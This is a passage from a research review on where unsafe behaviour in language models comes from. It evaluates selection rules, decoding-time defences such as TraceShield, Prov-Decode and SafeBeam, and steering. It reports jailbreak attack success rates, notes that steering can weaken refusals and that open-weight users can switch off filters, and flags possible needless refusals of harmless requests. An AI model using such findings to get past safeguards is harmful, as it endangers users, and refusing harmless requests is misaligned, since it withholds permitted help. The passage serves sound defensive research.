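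Some losses of accuracy are also much larger than the average. For the Llama student taught by the 7-billion-parameter teacher, the rule cut the GSM8K score from 33.8% to 16.7%. The 5.3% loss after reinforcement learning is doubtful because most of the GSM8K scores used to calculate it are identical to those from before that stage.

Pathmanathan and Huang also report the reduction when using the best layer for each model and benchmark. After SFT, it was 42.2%, 47.5% and 56.3% on the three safety tests. These figures are upper bounds because they chose the layers from the test results, whereas a developer would have to choose the layer before knowing which answers were harmful.

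The rule added almost no protection against attacks in which another model repeatedly revised its prompts to get past refusals. Deliberative alignment alone reduced their success rate from 88% to 68% for the Llama student and from 68% to 18% for a Qwen student. With the rule, the rates were 66% and 18%.

### Whether the starting checkpoint is the source

If harmful answers come from the starting checkpoint, different measures of closeness to it should mostly identify the same answers to avoid. In the detailed results, the answers they identify often differ. The KL rule keeps the response with the highest average divergence from the starting checkpoint. The table shows each student's attack success rate on DAN, averaged over the seven teachers.

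| Student | Single sample | KL rule | Layer 12 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 18.6% | 7.7% | 11.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 30.5% | 44.4% | 24.2% |
| Llama 1B | 26.5% | 16.7% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 1B | 32.1% | 28.0% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 27.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 20.5% | 11.0% | 10.4% |

The KL rule beat the layer 12 rule for three students, but it made Qwen 1.5B much less safe with every teacher. In that model, the responses whose predictions had moved furthest from the starting checkpoint were more often harmful, which is the opposite of what the attribution predicts. The paper's main illustration of the link between harm and low divergence uses Qwen 0.5B, the student for which the KL rule worked best.

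The results after reinforcement learning are harder to interpret because the paper's figures conflict. Its summary reports that the KL rule increased harmful answers on DAN by 14.2%, but the detailed results show an average reduction of 52%, and the KL rule beats the layer 12 rule in 11 of 12 cases. For the layer 12 rule, the summary and the detailed results agree.

Comparing teachers gives more direct evidence about where the unsafe behaviour came from. These are the Llama student's attack success rates when it answers once, before and after learning from three of the teachers.

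| Teacher | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting checkpoint) | 21.0% | 18.7% | 24.9% |
| Llama 8B | 18.5% | 11.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen 14B | 30.6% | 44.1% | 35.1% |
| Llama 70B | 37.4% | 47.3% | 45.0% |

All three students began as the same model, so the starting checkpoint cannot explain why one ended up so much safer than another. Two of the teachers made the student less safe than it was before. The new training may have weakened the refusals Meta had already taught the model, exposing knowledge it already had. Even then, the increase in harmful answers came from the new alignment data, not from behaviour that had survived it. Pathmanathan and Huang discuss the differences between teachers as a separate problem from retention, but the comparison shows that retention accounts for only part of the harm.

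The attribution also goes back only as far as the starting checkpoint, which in every case had already been through its developer's post-training. Only one experiment used true pre-trained models. It compared responses from five of the instruction-tuned models, before deliberative alignment, with those of their pre-trained versions and selected the least similar. At layer 12, this reduced harmful answers by 0.8% on DAN and 2.3% on StrongREJECT, but increased them by 0.5% on WildJailbreak.

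Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the uncertainty they attribute to the old model may come from teaching a model to reason rather than from instruction tuning in general. That is possible, but the experiment changed both the type of training and the distance between the two models. A pre-trained model may also process a chat so differently from an assistant that similarity between them is mostly noise. The result neither supports nor rules out the possibility that harmful behaviour is retained from pre-training. A better test would compare the deliberatively aligned students with the pre-trained models.

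This experiment also shows how much choosing the best layer can inflate the results. Layer 12 had almost no effect, yet the best layer for each model and test gave reductions of 9.2%, 19.9% and 13.8%.

### What the similarity score may be detecting

The score may just detect refusals. Deliberative alignment trains a student to refuse in a particular way, so the student's internal state at the end of a refusal should differ from the old model's. The two states may differ less at the end of a compliant answer, even a harmless one. The rule would then favour refusing harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, but would still do well on tests that contain only harmful requests.

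The paper's controls, which include random selection, two measures of the model's confidence, plots of response length, and comparisons between layers, do not address this possibility. Neither GSM8K nor MMLU contains harmless requests that sound alarming, so the researchers did not measure how often the rule causes needless refusals. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports both sides of this trade-off for an open-weight model from the company Reflection, which refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. The similarity rule needs the same kind of test and a comparison restricted to responses that comply. If the rule still separated harmful answers from harmless ones among those responses, it would be detecting more than refusal.

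The confidence controls suggest another explanation. Keeping the student's most confident response increased harmful answers after SFT by 46.2% on DAN, 75.5% on WildJailbreak and 87.2% on StrongREJECT, so harmful answers were often the more confident ones. Keeping the least confident response might therefore reduce harm without using the starting checkpoint, but the paper does not report this test. If it worked as well as the similarity rule, the checkpoint would not be needed to explain the reduction in harm.

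The classifier is also a weak point because it filtered the training data, rewarded the students during reinforcement learning and judged their answers in the safety tests. Any type of harm it misses could pass through all three stages unnoticed. Checking for this with a second judge would take little extra work.

Another useful control would replace the starting checkpoint with an unrelated model of similar ability. Internal vectors are arranged differently in different models, so the experiment would need to align them first or use the KL rule with models that share a vocabulary. If avoiding responses that resemble the unrelated model's worked just as well, the method would not depend on the student's own history. Scaling up the fine-tuning component in Nuti and colleagues' method would also test this idea, since it pushes a model away from its earlier version without selecting among finished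 responses.

### Reducing harm without finding its source

A method applied during generation can make a model refuse far more harmful requests without identifying where its unsafe behaviour came from. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes the next-token predictions of a safety-trained model into those of a less safe one. Across five pairs of models, this raised the refusal rate from 38.1% to 91.5% on one set of harmful requests and from 25.9% to 76.4% on another. Accuracy on mathematics and medical questions fell by only 0.4 percentage points. The method would work the same way whether the less safe model had learned its behaviour from web text or from faulty preference pairs.

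This study includes the kind of control that Pathmanathan and Huang's lacks. The researchers replaced the safety-trained model with one of the same size that had no alignment training. Refusals still rose by roughly 25 to 52 percentage points, and using the safety-trained model added about 25 more. Much of the improvement therefore came from the search procedure. Without the control, a reader would have credited all of it to safety training.

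The same experiments fit the evidence that safety training acts mainly on the opening of a response. In Llama-3.1-8B, starting the search without mixing raised refusals from 17.5% to 30.4%. Mixing the predictions for just the first three tokens raised the rate to 92.7%, and mixing beyond six tokens added only about 4 points. But if changing three tokens is enough to produce a refusal, a successful intervention on those tokens is weak evidence of where the rest of the harmful answer would have come from.

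Interventions can also create the harm that researchers are trying to explain. Steering adds a vector to a model's internal activations to change a trait such as its tone. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that steering can make models comply with more harmful requests even when the intended change is unrelated to safety. It traces much of this effect to a single direction. Removing that direction from the steering vector restored most of the lost safety and kept the intended change. So if a model becomes harmful when steered towards its earlier state, the cause may be a disrupted refusal mechanism rather than the return of old behaviour. Steering towards an unrelated trait with a vector of the same size would help to distinguish these explanations.

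### Blocking text that matches unsafe documents

Das and colleagues instead assume that models produce unsafe text by recalling particular documents. Two of their tools act during generation, and both use the Belief Conflict Index, the score that rises with the length and rarity of a phrase found in a collection of unsafe documents.

The first tool, TraceShield, checks a finished response. It finds every phrase that also occurs in the unsafe collection, scores each one, and replaces the whole response with a refusal if any score exceeds 20. The check takes less than 80 milliseconds per 100 tokens. On 5,200 adversarial prompts, it reduced OLMo 2's rate of unsafe responses from 41.8% to 14.6%, with a false-positive rate of 2.1%.

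The second tool, Prov-Decode, acts before the response is complete. It modifies beam search, a procedure that develops several partial responses in parallel and keeps the most probable. Each possible next token w receives the score

log P(w | text so far) − γV,

where V is 1 if the token would complete a matching phrase with an index above 20, and 0 otherwise. The constant γ sets the size of the penalty, and an infinite value forbids the token altogether. Suppose that γ is 2 and that the model gives "account" a probability of 0.6 and "details" a probability of 0.3. If only "account" would complete a match, its score falls from −0.51 to −2.51. "Details" scores −1.20 and wins.

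Prov-Decode reduced the unsafe rate to 12.4% and made generation 15% to 20% slower. Using both tools reduced the unsafe rate to 7.7%. If the tools had caught unsafe responses independently, the rate would have been about 4%. They probably miss many of the same responses, as expected given that they share an index and a score.

Blocking exact phrases may change the wording of a response more than its meaning. In Das and colleagues' example, Prov-Decode blocks the word "died", and the model continues with a word such as "hurt" or "harmed" instead. The fall in the unsafe rate suggests that blocking a phrase often changes the meaning too, perhaps because losing one term diverts the rest of the response.

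These results rely on phrase matches, which do not show that the model learned the text from the matching documents. A control using equally rare but harmless technical documents would show how much of the benefit comes from blocking rare phrases in general. The test set may also favour the method, because Das and colleagues labelled its prompts with training sources.

### Using labels learned in pre-training

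A model that has learned to recognise unsafe content could instead judge its own text as it writes. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) taught a 1.7-billion-parameter model to do this by placing a special warning token at random positions in the harmful documents of its pre-training corpus. The token filled about 5% of the positions in those documents and never appeared in safe text, so the model learned to predict it when the surrounding text was unsafe.

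Their decoding method, SafeBeam, uses those predictions. At each step, it extends every partial response with several possible next tokens and estimates how likely the warning token is to follow each extended response. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the warning token, then keeps the most probable responses among the rest. In this example, the model is starting its reply to the request for a fraudulent bank email.

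| Next word | Probability | Chance that the warning token follows |
|---|---|---|
| "Dear" | 50% | 30% |
| "Subject" | 25% | 22% |
| "Sorry" | 15% | 2% |
| "Banks" | 10% | 1% |

Ordinary decoding would most often begin with "Dear". SafeBeam discards "Dear" and "Subject", which leaves "Sorry" as the most probable word. However, the method always discards half of the options and has no fixed standard of safety, so if all four continuations were harmful, it would keep the two that looked least dangerous. It also depends on the model recognising the harm. Weng and colleagues found that models can often do this even when they comply.

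Maini and colleagues gave several models the same kind of safety training, then fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems to test whether the safety would last. Attack success rates were similarly low across the models before the mathematics training. Afterwards, the rate was 38.8% for a model with ordinary pre-training and 8.4% for one with the full set of pre-training changes and SafeBeam. Pre-training had evidently left a difference between the models that the earlier safety tests did not detect.

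SafeBeam produced only part of that improvement. The researchers had also rewritten harmful documents to explain their dangers and added refusals and moral lessons. The table shows the attack success rate after the mathematics training as they added each kind of text.

| Pre-training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful documents | 33.6% |
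| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |

The changes to the text therefore lowered the rate to 20.0% without the warning token. The token and SafeBeam appear to account for most of the remaining fall to 8.4%.

Maini and colleagues also compared a model that learned the token in pre-training with one that learned it only in fine-tuning. After the mathematics training, the rates were about 8% and 30% respectively. They conclude that "alignment is *not* unlearning", meaning that fine-tuning leaves behind unsafe behaviour acquired in pre-training. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of learning the token early, because the second model had standard pre-training, while the 8% matches the result for the full recipe, which also included the rewritten documents, refusals and moral lessons. A fairer comparison would give both models those texts and change only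 when they learned the token.

Sam and colleagues ran SafeBeam with ten partial responses at a time. They found that it works best when the warning token is present from the start, which supports the idea that the model needs long practice with the token. Earlier practice also made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests, but it answered the rest helpfully more often. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to match the token more closely to text that really was unsafe.

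### Matching remedies to causes

Choosing an intervention by its average effect can be dangerous, because a rule that corrects one kind of fault can make another worse. Pathmanathan and Huang's rule relies on the new behaviour being safer than the old. In the OLMo 2 case that Xiao and Aranguri investigated, DPO had made the model less safe, so selecting the responses least like the earlier checkpoint would probably favour compliance with harmful requests.

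Reversing the rule would favour refusals, but where the model complied 95% of the time, all eight samples would comply in about 66% of cases, leaving even a perfect selector no refusal to choose. When preference data has taught the model to comply, relabelling or removing the faulty pairs and rerunning preference training is a much better remedy than choosing among the model's answers.

The reversed rule could still help with diagnosis. A developer could apply the rule in each direction to a set of prompts that produce both safe and harmful answers. If keeping the responses most like the earlier checkpoint reduces harm, the developer should examine the data from the later stage first. If keeping the least similar responses reduces harm, the harmful behaviour may predate that stage, subject to the same controls for refusals and confidence. This test would take far less compute than retraining,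 and could help the developer choose which retraining experiment to run.

Das and colleagues propose a way to repair preference training itself. Because DPO reinforces unsafe text whenever it appears in a preferred response, they add a penalty to the loss when a phrase in that response has a high Belief Conflict Index. They report that this reduced unsafe responses from 41.8% to 16.1%. As written, though, the penalty cannot affect training. It depends only on a fixed response and on how common its words are in the corpus, so its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is zero. If the penalty produced the reported gain, their code must differ from the formula, perhaps by giving the affected pairs less weight. Using the index to find pairs for review would avoid this problem, although it would also flag rare harmless phrases.

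A coverage gap calls for new examples, since the existing data may contain nothing wrong to remove. If the model sometimes handles a prompt well, selecting among its answers can reduce harm immediately, and the developer can check the good answers and add them to the next round of training. If all eight samples are harmful, the developer has to find better answers elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues' experience with Claude suggests that answers explaining why an action is right will work better than examples of the action alone. For the comedians, this would mean adding more examples about intellectual property, with reasoning that shows when the policy applies.

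Unsafe behaviour that comes from retained knowledge is harder to fix after pre-training. A filter such as TraceShield or a decoding method such as SafeBeam can stop dangerous information from reaching users, but neither removes it from the model. Both also work only while the provider controls how the model runs, because anyone who downloads the weights can turn off the filter and use ordinary decoding. For a model with open weights, the stronger remedy is to remove precise dangerous facts from the corpus before pre-training, as O'Brien and colleagues did. A later user can then recover only what the model can infer from other text or read in the prompt.
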